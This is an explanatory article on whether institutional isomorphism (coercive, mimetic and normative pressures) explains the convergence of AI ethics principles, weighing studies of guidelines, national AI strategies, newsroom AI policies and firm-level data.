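# Institutional isomorphism as an explanation for the convergence of AI ethics principles

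## What is institutional isomorphism, and how could it be tested?

In the sociology of organizations, institutional isomorphism is the process by which organizations in one field become alike for reasons other than efficiency. The standard account is *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a 1983 paper by the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. They asked, "What makes organizations so similar?", and looked to the state, imitation and the professions for the answer. Scholars now use the theory to explain AI ethics principles, which are published and usually non-binding statements of the values that should guide the building and use of AI. They do so because companies, governments and other bodies issued many of these statements between about 2016 and 2020 and, as Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found in 2019, named much the same values.

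The phrase "iron cage" comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. He warned in the early twentieth century that the rational order of capitalism had become a cage, and that people might stay in it until the last ton of coal had burned. In organizations, this order took the form of bureaucracy, which Weber thought controlled people so efficiently that no society could undo it once it was established.

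Weber gave several causes for the spread of bureaucracy, including rulers' need to control their officials and citizens, but he considered competition between firms the most important. DiMaggio and Powell thought this was no longer true. Corporations and governments had long since become bureaucratic, yet organizations kept growing more alike, and the search for efficiency seemed to explain less and less of this. In their view, the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main cause. Somewhat paradoxically, managers who each try to change their own organization for sensible reasons together make the whole field more uniform.

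### Fields, and two kinds of isomorphism

DiMaggio and Powell wanted to explain why organizations are so similar, whereas most organization theory of the time tried to explain why they differ. To do this, they needed a unit larger than the firm or the industry, which they called the organizational field. A field consists of the organizations that together make up a recognized area of activity, including the main suppliers, customers, regulators and producers of similar goods or services. Two organizations can belong to the same field without dealing with each other if they have the same kinds of ties to the same third parties. For example, two hospitals in distant cities might answer to one ministry and buy from the same suppliers.

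A field forms gradually as its members deal with each other more often, some come to dominate others, each has more information to handle, and they start to see themselves as engaged in a common enterprise. DiMaggio and Powell called this process structuration. Fields tend to become much less varied as they become established. American textbook publishing, for example, began with many kinds of publisher and settled into two, the large bureaucratic generalist and the small specialist.

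Some of this narrowing has an ordinary economic explanation. Under competitive isomorphism, organizations grow alike because poorly adapted ones fail or because managers learn what works. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that explanation for fields with free and open competition, and for early adopters of a new practice, who usually want better performance. They thought it was incomplete for other cases because organizations also compete for political power and for legitimacy, the general view that an organization's conduct is proper, which helps it keep support and resources. Once enough organizations have adopted a practice, a newcomer may adopt it mainly because it would look odd without it. This process, called institutional isomorphism, can continue without evidence that the practice makes anyone more efficient.

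Efficiency may still rise, but DiMaggio and Powell suspected that when it does, the similarity itself is often the cause. An organization that resembles others in its field deals with them more easily, attracts staff who are building careers there, and fits the categories that funders use to award grants and contracts.

### Three mechanisms

Coercive isomorphism occurs when an organization changes in response to pressure from the state, from other organizations it depends on, or from the expectations of the surrounding society. In the simplest case, a government passes an environmental law and manufacturers install pollution controls. Because political decisions usually apply to a whole class of organizations, with little allowance for local circumstances, every member of the class ends up with much the same equipment, reports and offices.

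The pressure does not have to come as an order. The paper gives the example of neighbourhood organizations committed to participatory democracy. Many did not want a chain of command, but the organizations developed hierarchies because their funders were hierarchical and used to dealing with people who held a title and had the authority to sign for things.

DiMaggio and Powell drew twelve hypotheses from the three mechanisms, six about single organizations and six about whole fields. Four are relevant here. The more an organization depends on another, the more it should come to resemble it, and this effect should be stronger when its resources come from few sources. A field should be more uniform when its members all rely on one source of support, or on several similar ones. It should also be more uniform when they deal often with state agencies.

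Mimetic isomorphism results from uncertainty. When managers face a problem whose causes they do not understand, or a goal that nobody has defined well, working out an answer from scratch would be expensive, so they copy an organization that seems successful or legitimate. That organization may not know it is being copied, or may not want to be. Employees who change jobs also carry models with them, and consulting firms and trade associations spread them deliberately. In the late nineteenth century, the Japanese government sent officials abroad to study institutions that appeared to work, then modeled its courts, army and police on French ones and its navy and postal system on British ones.

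DiMaggio and Powell expected imitation to be strongest where the link between means and ends is uncertain and where goals are ambiguous, both for single organizations and for whole fields. They also expected a field to converge faster when it offers few visible models to copy. Large organizations in the United States, for example, chose among a small number of big consulting firms, each of which carried a few designs from client to client, so even managers who wanted something different had few alternatives.

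Normative isomorphism works through the people organizations employ. Members of an occupation try to define how their work should be done, control who enters it, and establish a body of knowledge that justifies their independence. Universities teach that knowledge, and professional associations keep graduates in touch after they join different employers. Employers filter staff by recruiting from the same few schools, hiring from rivals, and promoting along similar paths, until the people at the top of different organizations see the same problems and consider the same solutions proper. DiMaggio and Powell cite a 1977 study of school superintendents in Wisconsin, which found their backgrounds and outlooks so alike that chance seemed to govern their further careers.

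This mechanism should be stronger where an organization relies on academic credentials to choose its managers and staff, and where its managers are active in trade and professional associations. Organizations should also be more similar in more professionalized fields. The last of the twelve hypotheses, that more structured fields will be more uniform, fits all three mechanisms about equally well, though DiMaggio and Powell observed that professionalization and structuration tend to advance together.

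### Legitimacy and decoupling

Much of this rests on an earlier paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*, in which Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why formal structures such as departments, programmes and written policies were so common when research kept finding that they had little to do with daily work. Organizations ignored rules, did not carry out decisions, and inspected work too vaguely to coordinate it. If the structures did not control the work, organizations must have had them for some other benefit.

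Meyer and Rowan argued that that benefit was legitimacy. Modern societies hold shared beliefs about how a proper organization looks, which they called rationalized myths. A myth in this sense is a belief that people take for granted without checking its effect on results, and it need not be false. An organization that builds the expected elements into its structure can justify its conduct to courts, investors, employees and the public, while one that omits them is open to charges of negligence. In their examples, a building needs No Smoking signs whether or not anybody enforces them, and a firm benefits from having economists produce econometric analyses even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them", because after a failure its managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

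Vocabulary matters as much as structure in this account. Meyer and Rowan thought a very important part of becoming isomorphic with the environment was the evolution of an organization's language, the terms it uses to describe its goals, procedures and policies. Outsiders tend to trust an organization that describes itself in accepted terms, and are more willing to fund it or work for it.

The accepted structure may interfere with an organization's work, while strictly controlling the work for efficiency may expose how little it matches the structure. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations needing both the structure and efficiency would keep the structure separate from the work. This is called decoupling, a gap between the policies or structures an organization displays and what it does. Decoupled organizations rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. Meyer and Rowan expected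 decoupling mostly where outsiders have trouble judging the output, as with schools and research units, and less where customers can examine the product and go elsewhere.

Isomorphism and decoupling can each occur without the other. For example, organizations might all adopt the same policy and carry it out, which would be isomorphism without decoupling. Changes made for show can also have real effects later. DiMaggio and Powell conceded that schools and firms often make the changes governments require largely for show, but they pointed to research in which the specialists hired for these changes went on to argue for their own functions and, over time, altered the balance of power inside the organization.

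The theory also does not imply that managers act in bad faith. DiMaggio and Powell stated explicitly that they were explaining which options managers regard as rational or prudent, not the managers' state of mind. Two of their three mechanisms, the mimetic and the normative, work largely through unexamined assumptions. For example, normative isomorphism includes the case of a manager who learned in graduate school that responsible organizations have a certain kind of policy and who writes one out of conviction. Evidence that managers were sincere therefore does not count against the theory, and cynicism is only weak evidence for it.

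Meyer and Rowan noted that powerful organizations also try to write their own goals and procedures into the rules that everyone else must follow. In their example, car manufacturers try to influence public opinion, legal standards and the courts' view of what makes a car adequate. When a large firm's policy matches the official standard, the firm may have conformed to the standard or helped to write it.

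### Telling the mechanisms apart

All three mechanisms predict the same outcome. Suppose fifty hospitals have set up the same kind of committee. A ministry may have required it, the hospitals may have copied a famous hospital's, or their administrators may have taken the same training course. The committee may also simply work, in which case competitive isomorphism would be enough to explain the similarity. The similarity alone cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

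DiMaggio and Powell described their three types of isomorphism as analytic distinctions that observers could not always separate in practice, and one of their own cases shows why. A large public television station reorganized itself into divisions on the advice of a consulting firm. Some divisions ended up duplicating each other's work, and the station's managers doubted that the new structure was more efficient, but they expected it to convince corporate sponsors and potential partners that a sleepy non-profit had become more businesslike. The paper presents this as imitation, which fits the consultants' role in spreading the model between organizations. But the station also wanted the sponsors' money, which makes the change look a good deal like a response to subtle coercion.

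In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999), Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein examined 26 articles that had tried to measure parts of the theory and found that only two covered all three mechanisms. Researchers gave mimetic isomorphism far more attention than its place in the 1983 paper justified, and they often credited imitation with patterns that coercion could also have produced. A common way to measure imitation is to count how many similar organizations have already adopted a practice and check whether the next one becomes more likely to follow. But the count will also rise if a funder is pressing its grantees to adopt the practice, or if a professional association is promoting it to its members, so a study that measures only one mechanism cannot rule out the other two.

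Better evidence has to come from the process that led to the similarity, starting with the timing of adoption. DiMaggio and Powell cite research by Lynne Zucker and Pamela Tolbert on civil service reform in American cities. Among early adopters, reform was related to a city's size, immigrant population, social make-up and the strength of its political reformers. Among late adopters, those features no longer predicted reform, which suggests that cities were now following a shared idea of what a proper city government looked like rather than responding to their own needs. Timing therefore separates institutional from competitive isomorphism fairly well, but it is less useful for separating the three institutional mechanisms. A burst of adoption just after a new law or funding rule, confined to the organizations it covers, would point to coercion, but organizations may also act early because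 they see a law coming, so the pressure can begin before the law is passed.

If organizations copy one another, later ones should resemble particular earlier ones, especially those that were prominent or successful, and should reproduce incidental features that serve no purpose. David Knoke's study of municipal reform, which DiMaggio and Powell also cite, found that regional differences came less from the make-up of the population than from cities following neighbours that had already reformed. Shared wording between two documents is also useful evidence of copying, provided the researcher can exclude a common source, such as a consultant who drafted both.

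Coercion can be tested by comparing organizations that are similar in most respects but depend on different patrons. In the 1930s, for example, the United Charities changed the methods and even the philosophy of the social service agencies that relied on its support. Dependence would be a good explanation for these changes if agencies with other sources of money did not make them, but a poor one if those agencies changed just as much at the same time.

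Testing for normative isomorphism requires facts about careers, such as where the people who wrote a policy studied, which associations they belonged to and who employed them before. Organizations whose staff share a background should converge even without a common funder or an obvious leader to copy, and organizations that recruit from elsewhere should converge later. The inference is weaker if an employer chose its staff because it had already decided on the policy, so here too the evidence must show that the hiring came before the decision.

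## How far did AI ethics principles converge?

The theory has something to explain only if the principles are alike. The main attempt to measure this is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, in which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) recorded the values named in each of 84 documents. They saw a convergence emerging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm), responsibility, and privacy. They also found that the organizations that issued the documents interpreted all five in substantially different ways.

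### The 84 documents

No database of AI ethics guidelines existed, so the team searched for them. They found 27 documents through four web pages that listed AI ethics resources, 28 more through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", another 17 through references in the documents already found, and 12 more before the search closed on 23 April 2019. The team accepted only texts by institutions, in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and excluded legislation, official standards and academic articles.

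One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers used the ethics literature to sort the tags into themes and arrived at eleven principles. The counts therefore record themes rather than exact words, so a document can count towards non-maleficence without containing the term.

Companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Academic and research institutions issued nine, intergovernmental or supranational bodies eight, and non-profits and professional associations seven each. The rest came from industry alliances, a federation of trade unions, a political party and a handful of others. The 19 company documents came from only 16 companies, because Microsoft, IBM and Intel each issued two, and the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, issued three of the other documents. When an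 organization repeats its own principles, the Counts for those principles rise, but the repetition isn't further evidence that different organizations agree.

Only 24 of the documents addressed the issuer's own staff, members or sphere of activity, so many were not promises about the issuer's own conduct. Both of Intel's texts, for example, made recommendations to policymakers. A company that asks governments to protect privacy would be counted the same way as one that promises to protect it in its own products.

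Most of the sample also comes from a few places and a few years. American issuers produced 21 documents, EU institutions and organizations in member states 19, and British issuers, whom the team counted separately, 13. Together they account for 63% of the total. Jobin and colleagues date 88% of the documents to after 2016. Their list contains ten from 2011 to 2016, 24 from 2017, 36 from 2018 and six from early 2019. The other eight have no firm date, and the 88% appears to include them. Strictly speaking, convergence means growing more alike over time. The team pooled all the years, so its counts show how similar the documents were, but not whether the later ones were more similar than the earlier ones.

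### What the counts show

The table gives the number of documents in which Jobin and colleagues found each principle, with some of the terms they counted under it.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Terms counted include |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, harm, bodily or mental integrity |
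| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust only |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity only |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

None of the eleven principles appears in every document. Each of the first five appears in more than half, but this does not mean that more than half contain all five. Transparency is absent from 11 of the 84 documents, justice from 16, non-maleficence and responsibility from 24 each, and privacy from 37. These 112 absences could be spread so that every document lacks at least one of the five, or they could overlap so that all 47 documents that mention privacy also mention the other four. The number of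 documents containing all five could therefore be anything from 0 to 47. It would be about 17 if the principles were distributed independently of one another.

Smaller combinations of principles have a larger guaranteed overlap. Transparency is missing from 11 documents and justice from 16, so at most 27 lack either one and at least 57 must name both. At least 33 must name those two and non-maleficence, and at least nine must name all three and responsibility.

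Two issuers have similar principles only if their lists overlap. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) provides more direct evidence of overlap. It identified eight themes in a draft dataset of 32 documents, and reported that many of the documents addressed all eight and every one addressed at least a few. Although "many" is imprecise and the sample was smaller, this suggests that the real overlap among the 84 documents is well above zero.

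The broad categories also make agreement look greater than narrow ones would. Non-maleficence covers safety, security, harm, precaution, protection and integrity, so a document about malicious hacking and one that opposes military uses of AI can both count towards it. Justice and fairness takes in about sixteen terms, while dignity and trust have one each. Some of the gap between the 68 documents counted for justice and the 13 for dignity may therefore come from the coding, though probably not all of it, since the team built its categories from the text and a value that issuers discuss often will collect more terms.

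### Do other reviews find the same core?

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) found much the same principles as the Zurich study by Jobin and colleagues, in a slightly different order. It compared 21 prominent guidelines. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them (81%), and transparency, safety and the common good each appeared in 15. In the Zurich study, privacy ranked fifth, at 56%. Hagendorff looked only at guidelines that tried to cover AI ethics comprehensively, which would tend to raise the share for any common value. He also counted explainability, which appeared in ten guidelines, separately from transparency, while Jobin and colleagues combined the two.

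The Harvard themes also resemble the Zurich list. They include privacy, accountability, fairness and non-discrimination, safety and security, and transparency and explainability, along with human control of technology, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values. Just under half of the 32 documents referred to human rights. The study, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, was meant to provide a yardstick. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), lead author Jessica Fjeld recalled noticing recurring vocabulary in early 2018 and wondering, "how similar was it really?"

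These reviews are less independent than they look, because all but two of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines are also in the Zurich sample in some version. The exceptions are the Beijing AI Principles and the OECD's principles, which both came out after the Zurich team had stopped searching. Agreement between the two reviews shows mainly that different researchers coded much the same documents in much the same way. This is a useful check on the coding, but it provides little evidence about documents that neither review included.

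The Zurich sample has large gaps. It includes African and South American countries only through international or supranational bodies, and it has no document from a Chinese issuer, perhaps partly because the researchers did not read Chinese. Following references from one document to the next also tends to find texts whose authors knew of one another, and these are more likely to be alike than texts written in isolation.

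The reviews leave out organizations that published no principles. Hagendorff noted that Facebook and Twitter had issued only isolated statements of good conduct, with no systematic guidelines, and only a small share of AI firms published principles at all. The reviews therefore describe similarity among the organizations that published principles, but they cannot show that the whole organizational field had become uniform.

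### Governments

National AI strategies are a partial remedy, because a researcher can list every country and check whether it has one. These strategies deal largely with research funding, skills and industry, but most include a section on ethics.

In *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, Radu (2021) compared 12 strategies from 2017 to 2019, including those of Canada, China, France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. All except the Chinese and American strategies stressed designing ethical principles. Governments generally preferred these to binding rules, a choice later disputed in Europe. Many governments also planned similar advisory bodies. Britain announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Germany a Data Ethics Commission, and Singapore an advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data. Industry often took part in the drafting. In South Korea, the committee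 responsible had 25 private-sector representatives and five government officials.

Countries combined ethics with different priorities. Canada concentrated on academic excellence, South Korea on skills, and Germany on technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The French strategy treated ethics partly as a condition for public acceptance of AI, which is a different reason for wanting principles than protecting rights.

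In August 2026, Faveri and Bhasin published a much larger study, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories, found 95, and coded 74 of them. Ethical AI use appeared as a principle in 68 of the 74, second only to support for national AI research, which appeared in 71. Human rights appeared as a goal in only 23. Fewer than 35 strategies mentioned human dignity or diversity and inclusion, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern divergence within convergence, meaning that governments adopt similar high-level language but differ on the commitments that would give it content.

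Their sample includes Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia, so it fills some of the gap that the earlier reviews left, although it excludes strategies that were not in English. Broad categories are again a problem. "Ethical AI use" combines ten narrower codes, including privacy, transparency, reliability and upholding digital or human rights. The 23 strategies are therefore those that made human rights a goal, and the other 51 may still have mentioned them.

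Faveri and Bhasin's study is good evidence that most strategies contain ethical language, but it is poor evidence for their further conclusion that convergence accelerated after 2020. They plotted the raw number of strategies containing each code in each year, and the number of strategies varied widely, from 18 in 2019 to five in 2022. A code's count could therefore rise or fall simply because more or fewer governments published that year. Percentages would normally solve this, but Faveri and Bhasin thought the yearly groups were too small for percentages to be reliable.

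Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with regional ones. African Union members' strategies matched their regional strategy most closely. EU members agreed with the European Commission on regulation and economic aims but gave less attention to diversity and inclusion. The Nordic and Baltic countries shared little with their region beyond broad ethical values. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with limited capacity for AI policy used the continental strategy as a blueprint. That is plausible, but similar content does not show whether the continental strategy influenced the national ones or the reverse.

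Two other studies point to differences despite the common themes. *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023) found that EU countries emphasized control more, while Britain, the United States and Ireland (itself an EU member) placed more emphasis on promotion led by the private sector. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared 25 countries' strategies up to June 2025 and found that governments faced the same issues but chose different solutions. Only a few strategies had sections on the environmental effects of AI, much as sustainability had appeared in only 14 of the 84 earlier documents.

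### The same words with different meanings

In the passages behind the Zurich counts, which are the best evidence on meaning, Jobin and colleagues found that issuers disagreed about what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom or what it applied to, and how to put it into practice.

Transparency was the most common of the eleven principles, but issuers wanted developers to disclose different things: source code, the limitations of a system, the use of data, or investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. The difference matters in practice because an audit can let an outsider check what a company has done, whereas a company can keep a technical tool entirely under its own control.

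Companies wrote considerably more about fairness and bias than about discrimination, a word with a legal meaning in many countries. In discussing fairness, public bodies gave particular attention to jobs and democracy. The documents variously assigned responsibility to developers, designers, institutions or industry, and they disagreed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable or only humans could. Some of the principles also conflict when applied. For example, larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them can reduce people's control over their own data.

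Jobin and colleagues did not report how many documents took each position, so the amount of disagreement is unknown. Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from missing definitions. Issuers often left privacy undefined and rarely defined responsibility, and an undefined term is compatible with almost any interpretation. Microsoft's principles, which ran to 75 words in the version that Hagendorff reviewed, and the guideline from the engineers' association IEEE, which ran to more than 108,000, both count as naming privacy.

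Convergence in wording is therefore well supported, at least among the organizations that chose to publish principles and the governments that wrote strategies. Shared wording alone matters for the theory because Meyer and Rowan emphasize vocabulary. The evidence for convergence in meaning is much weaker. Issuers that explained their terms often did so differently, and when terms were left unexplained, readers cannot tell from the documents whether the issuers agreed.

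## Which pressures made the principles alike?

No published study seems to have tested institutional isomorphism directly on the ethics principles of 2016 to 2020. Most writing on AI that names the theory applies it to something else. *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (2021) uses all three pressures to discuss how AI technologies gain legitimacy, and *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (2025) applies them to AI in accounting. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) mentions mimetic isomorphism in discussing the legitimacy of technology firms. The clearest application to AI policies concerns news organizations, and mostly documents from 2023. The evidence for the earlier principles is indirect and comes largely from studies of governments and company hiring that draw on other theories.

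### Public anger and the prospect of regulation

Between 2016 and 2020, no general AI law required anyone to publish ethics principles. The European Commission did not propose its AI Act until April 2021. Coercive pressure in those earlier years would have had to come from public expectations, from laws that organizations anticipated, or from others they depended on.

Public expectations clearly played some part. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Jobin and colleagues, describes how national and international bodies responded to fears about AI by appointing expert committees, which then wrote many of the documents. *Human Capital’s Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) recounts the best-known corporate case, in which Google employees protested against Maven, a Pentagon contract that applied machine learning to drone imagery. Google published its AI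 principles in 2018, and that October it stopped competing for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with those principles.

Scandals cannot have started the wave of principles, however. Many of the documents in the 2019 review were written before March 2018, when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became the subject of a major scandal for misusing Facebook users' data.

Hagendorff thinks companies were trying to prevent regulation. In his account, companies can use their guidelines to suggest to legislators that self-governance is sufficient, and can point to their membership of associations such as the Partnership on AI when binding law is discussed. This motive would explain why a company published guidelines at all. It could also explain some of the content, since a company hoping to reassure legislators would address the worries they had already voiced. But Hagendorff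 infers the motive from how companies could use the guidelines, which is weaker evidence than records of how they decided to write them.

If outside pressure mattered, the companies most exposed to it should have been the most likely to publish principles. Ahmed and Jia's data fit this loosely. Most of the companies they searched were private firms or startups, yet 86 of the 125 that had published principles were publicly traded. In most of Ahmed and Jia's models, larger firms were also more likely to have principles. Large listed companies attract more scrutiny, but they also have more lawyers and policy staff to write such documents, so this pattern alone does not show that coercion led them to publish.

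The case for coercion is stronger where a regulator already has rules in force. In *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine practitioners from different organizations in the British financial sector and found that they managed AI risk in similar ways. All relied on human oversight and testing, and the interviewees themselves connected both to regulators' demands. McGee calls this coercive isomorphism. The sample is small, and the interviews concern practices rather than principles.

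### From the OECD to the G20

Agreements between governments also spread similar principles. In May 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. In June the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles drawn from them. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD, so governments with very different political systems had accepted much the same text within weeks.

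Here one body plainly adopted another's wording. It is less clear that anyone was coerced, since the principles were not binding and a government gave up little by endorsing them. The principles also came too late to explain the similarity that Jobin and colleagues measured. At most, they could have shaped later national strategies and company principles.

Harrison (2024), in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, examined a slower change by comparing official EU and American documents from 2018 to 2023. An American executive order of February 2019 focused on technological leadership and contained little about ethics beyond a call for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems. Another order in December 2020 set out nine principles for federal agencies. By January 2023, the American standards agency NIST had published a risk framework whose list of characteristics of trustworthy AI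 closely matched the EU's.

Harrison then tested four explanations for this shift. Harrison found no evidence that the EU had coerced the United States, and too little evidence that American officials had learned from a European policy they considered successful. Harrison accepted the other two explanations, emulation and competition. Emulation means adopting a norm because it seems appropriate, which is close to mimetic isomorphism. Competition means adopting a norm for economic advantage, which is closer to an ordinary efficiency motive than to any of DiMaggio and Powell's mechanisms. The American documents reflected this motive by repeatedly treating public trust as a condition for the wide use of AI.

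The evidence for European influence is thinner than these verdicts suggest. American documents that stress rights and trust show that officials valued these principles, but not that they took them from the EU. Harrison found only one reference to the EU's ethics guidelines in the American documents, alongside the OECD principles and the United States' own. Harrison also sees EU influence in the OECD text, because nearly all of it matches the EU guidelines of April 2019. But the two texts came out only about six weeks apart, so the match doesn't show which group of drafters influenced the other. The finding on coercion needs similar caution, since governments rarely admit in official documents that they gave in to foreign pressure.

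The companies that published AI principles before 2020 had no common government deadline, unlike those in a more recent agreement. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed that September. If all six companies set up similar teams that month, the deadline would be the obvious explanation. None of these studies makes this comparison.

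### Imitation among news organizations

Becker, Simon and Crum apply the theory by name in *Policies in Parallel?* (2023) and give most weight to imitation. They contacted 207 news outlets and professional bodies in twelve countries and obtained 52 AI policies. Of these, 47 called for transparency about AI use, 44 required some human supervision, and only four mentioned any way of enforcing the rules. Becker and colleagues attribute the similarity largely to uncertainty after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when publishers had to decide quickly what to do about a technology they did not yet understand.

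The policies counted as alike on almost two thirds of the coded features, but the threshold was low. A feature counted as homogeneous if more than 60% of the policies were the same in that respect. For a yes-or-no feature, at least half of the policies will always match, so 60% is not far above the minimum. Policies that left out the same topic also counted as alike, including the 48 that did not mention enforcement.

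The preprint also includes a more direct test for copying. Becker and colleagues removed numbers, punctuation and common words such as "the" from each policy and then listed every sequence of five consecutive words. Each policy became a vector, a long list of numbers recording how often each sequence occurred in it. They compared every pair of policies by cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

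Here A and B are the two vectors, A · B is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |A| and |B| are their lengths. A distance of 0 means the two texts use the same sequences in the same proportions, and 1 means they share none. For example, if two policies each contain 100 different sequences, each occurring once, and share 50, the distance is 1 − 50/(10 × 10), or 0.5. Five-word sequences are short enough to recur when one author borrows from another, but long enough that they should seldom match by chance.

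Two early policies, from the BBC and the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, were at the centre of the main cluster, as would be expected if later publishers had used them as models. But a text can also be central because it contains widely used phrases, and the two most similar policies in the sample were those of the British broadcaster ITN and Canada's CBC.

To judge whether the AI policies were unusually alike, Becker and colleagues ran the same comparison on ten general editorial guidelines, which were more alike than the AI policies. The most common distance between editorial guidelines was 0.4 to 0.6, while for the AI policies it was above 0.6. The benchmark is small and deliberately overrepresents German-language publishers, and the researchers had machine-translated 31 of the 52 AI policies, which could have created or destroyed matches. Even so, the result does not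 support the idea that the AI policies had converged unusually.

Becker and colleagues conclude that convergence in wording had begun but was not complete, because editorial guidelines have had much longer to grow alike. That is possible, but a single measurement cannot show whether policies are growing alike or will stay different. If low similarity counts as an early stage of isomorphism and high similarity as a late one, no single measurement could count against the theory, though a second one some years later could.

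The peer-reviewed version, which Becker, Simon and Crum published in *Digital Journalism* in 2025, omits the cosine comparison. In the preprint, they had appealed to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to argue that publishers had modeled parts of their policies on one another. In the later version they drop that argument and acknowledge that shared journalistic values and concerns about AI might explain the similarity instead. They still consider isomorphism plausible, and in both versions they state that the study cannot establish causality. The later version also reports that one of the three had found, in continuing fieldwork, that the BBC and Bavarian guidelines inspired other publishers. Interviews of that kind would be better evidence of how the policies became similar than any measure of similarity.

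Some publishers declined to share their policies because they feared looking amateurish beside their peers. This fits the theory well, since it suggests that they judged their policies partly by how other publishers would see them. Earlier studies of newsrooms' social media rules fit less well, because they found little similarity even though social media had also been new and uncertain. Of the 39 AI policies from commercially funded organizations, 30 listed both permitted and prohibited uses, compared with 4 of the 13 from publicly funded ones. DiMaggio and Powell would expect organizations with different sources of money to differ, but the two groups may simply have had different needs.

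Of the 33 policies with a known date, 29 came out in 2023. The study therefore mainly covers a rush of policies after ChatGPT, in a single industry with a strong professional culture. It shows how one could look for imitation in the principles of 2016 to 2020, but it offers little direct evidence about them.

### Scientists and their training

Companies hire AI scientists from a limited number of universities, so normative isomorphism is a natural candidate explanation. But some authors define it too broadly. *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability*, for example, uses "normative" to cover ethics and culture in general. By that definition, any ethics document would be evidence of normative pressure. DiMaggio and Powell meant the influence of the professions, which is narrower and easier to test.

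Ahmed and Jia provide the best data on this question. Their own explanation is that scarce employees can bargain for the policies they want, and they do not use the theory of isomorphism. They listed 8,734 firms that held AI patents or had posted at least five AI job advertisements in 2019, and six research assistants searched the web for each firm's principles. Only 125 firms, or 1.4%, had published any in English.

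The principles had very similar content, with privacy, transparency, fairness and bias as the main themes. Ahmed and Jia suggest that firms borrowed ideas from public organizations. They based this view on the texts of the 86 publicly traded firms, which they analyzed with topic modeling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. Many of the leading words in every group, such as "data", "systems" and "human", would appear in almost any document about AI. The result agrees with the earlier reviews, but it does not measure how closely one firm's text resembles another's.

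Ahmed and Jia then examined which firms had principles. Demand for AI scientists, measured by job advertisements that required a PhD, raised the odds by 22% per unit. Collaboration with university researchers raised them by 28%, and hiring from universities that did more research on responsible AI raised them by 19%. Each unit is a step on a logarithmic scale, not one more advertisement or paper. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 22% increase would take a firm from a 10% chance of having principles to about 12%. The number of AI patents had no detectable effect. Ahmed and Jia take this as a sign that firms were influenced by the scientists who publish research, who tend to advocate responsible AI, rather than by AI development in general.

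These are correlations from 496 observations rather than all 8,734 firms, because the models required financial data that most firms lacked. Firms that do a lot of research may notice AI's risks sooner, or they may be more prominent and face more criticism. The estimate for university collaboration does not adjust for how much research a firm publishes overall, so it may partly reflect the size of the firm's laboratory. Ahmed and Jia averaged demand and collaboration over the preceding three years, which makes it less likely that the principles came first and attracted the scientists, but a third factor could still have caused both.

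Bargaining power also resembles coercion more than shared professional belief. A firm that cannot replace its scientists depends on them, and DiMaggio and Powell's coercive mechanism works through dependence, although they meant dependence on other organizations. Ahmed and Jia's strongest evidence for scarcity supports this reading. Demand for scientists in deep learning, where the shortage was worst, predicted principles, while demand for other AI scientists with PhDs did not. If doctoral training alone were responsible, both should have had an effect.

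University training is the study's closest measure of normative isomorphism, and it has the weakest result. Its p-value was 0.083, so a result at least this strong would turn up about 8% of the time if training had no effect. The usual threshold is 5%. Moreover, the study explains which firms published principles, not why the principles were alike. Testing that would require checking whether firms that hired from the same departments wrote more similar texts than firms that hired from different ones.

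### Same problems, or the same moral source?

Organizations might also have reached the same principles independently because they faced the same problems. Systems trained on personal data raise questions of privacy wherever people use them, and those that reject loan applicants raise questions of fairness and explanation. Becker and colleagues call AI itself a coercive force because it has broadly similar effects on publishers everywhere. But for DiMaggio and Powell, coercion comes from other organizations and from social expectations, so the effects Becker and colleagues describe are an example of organizations facing the same problems rather than of coercion.

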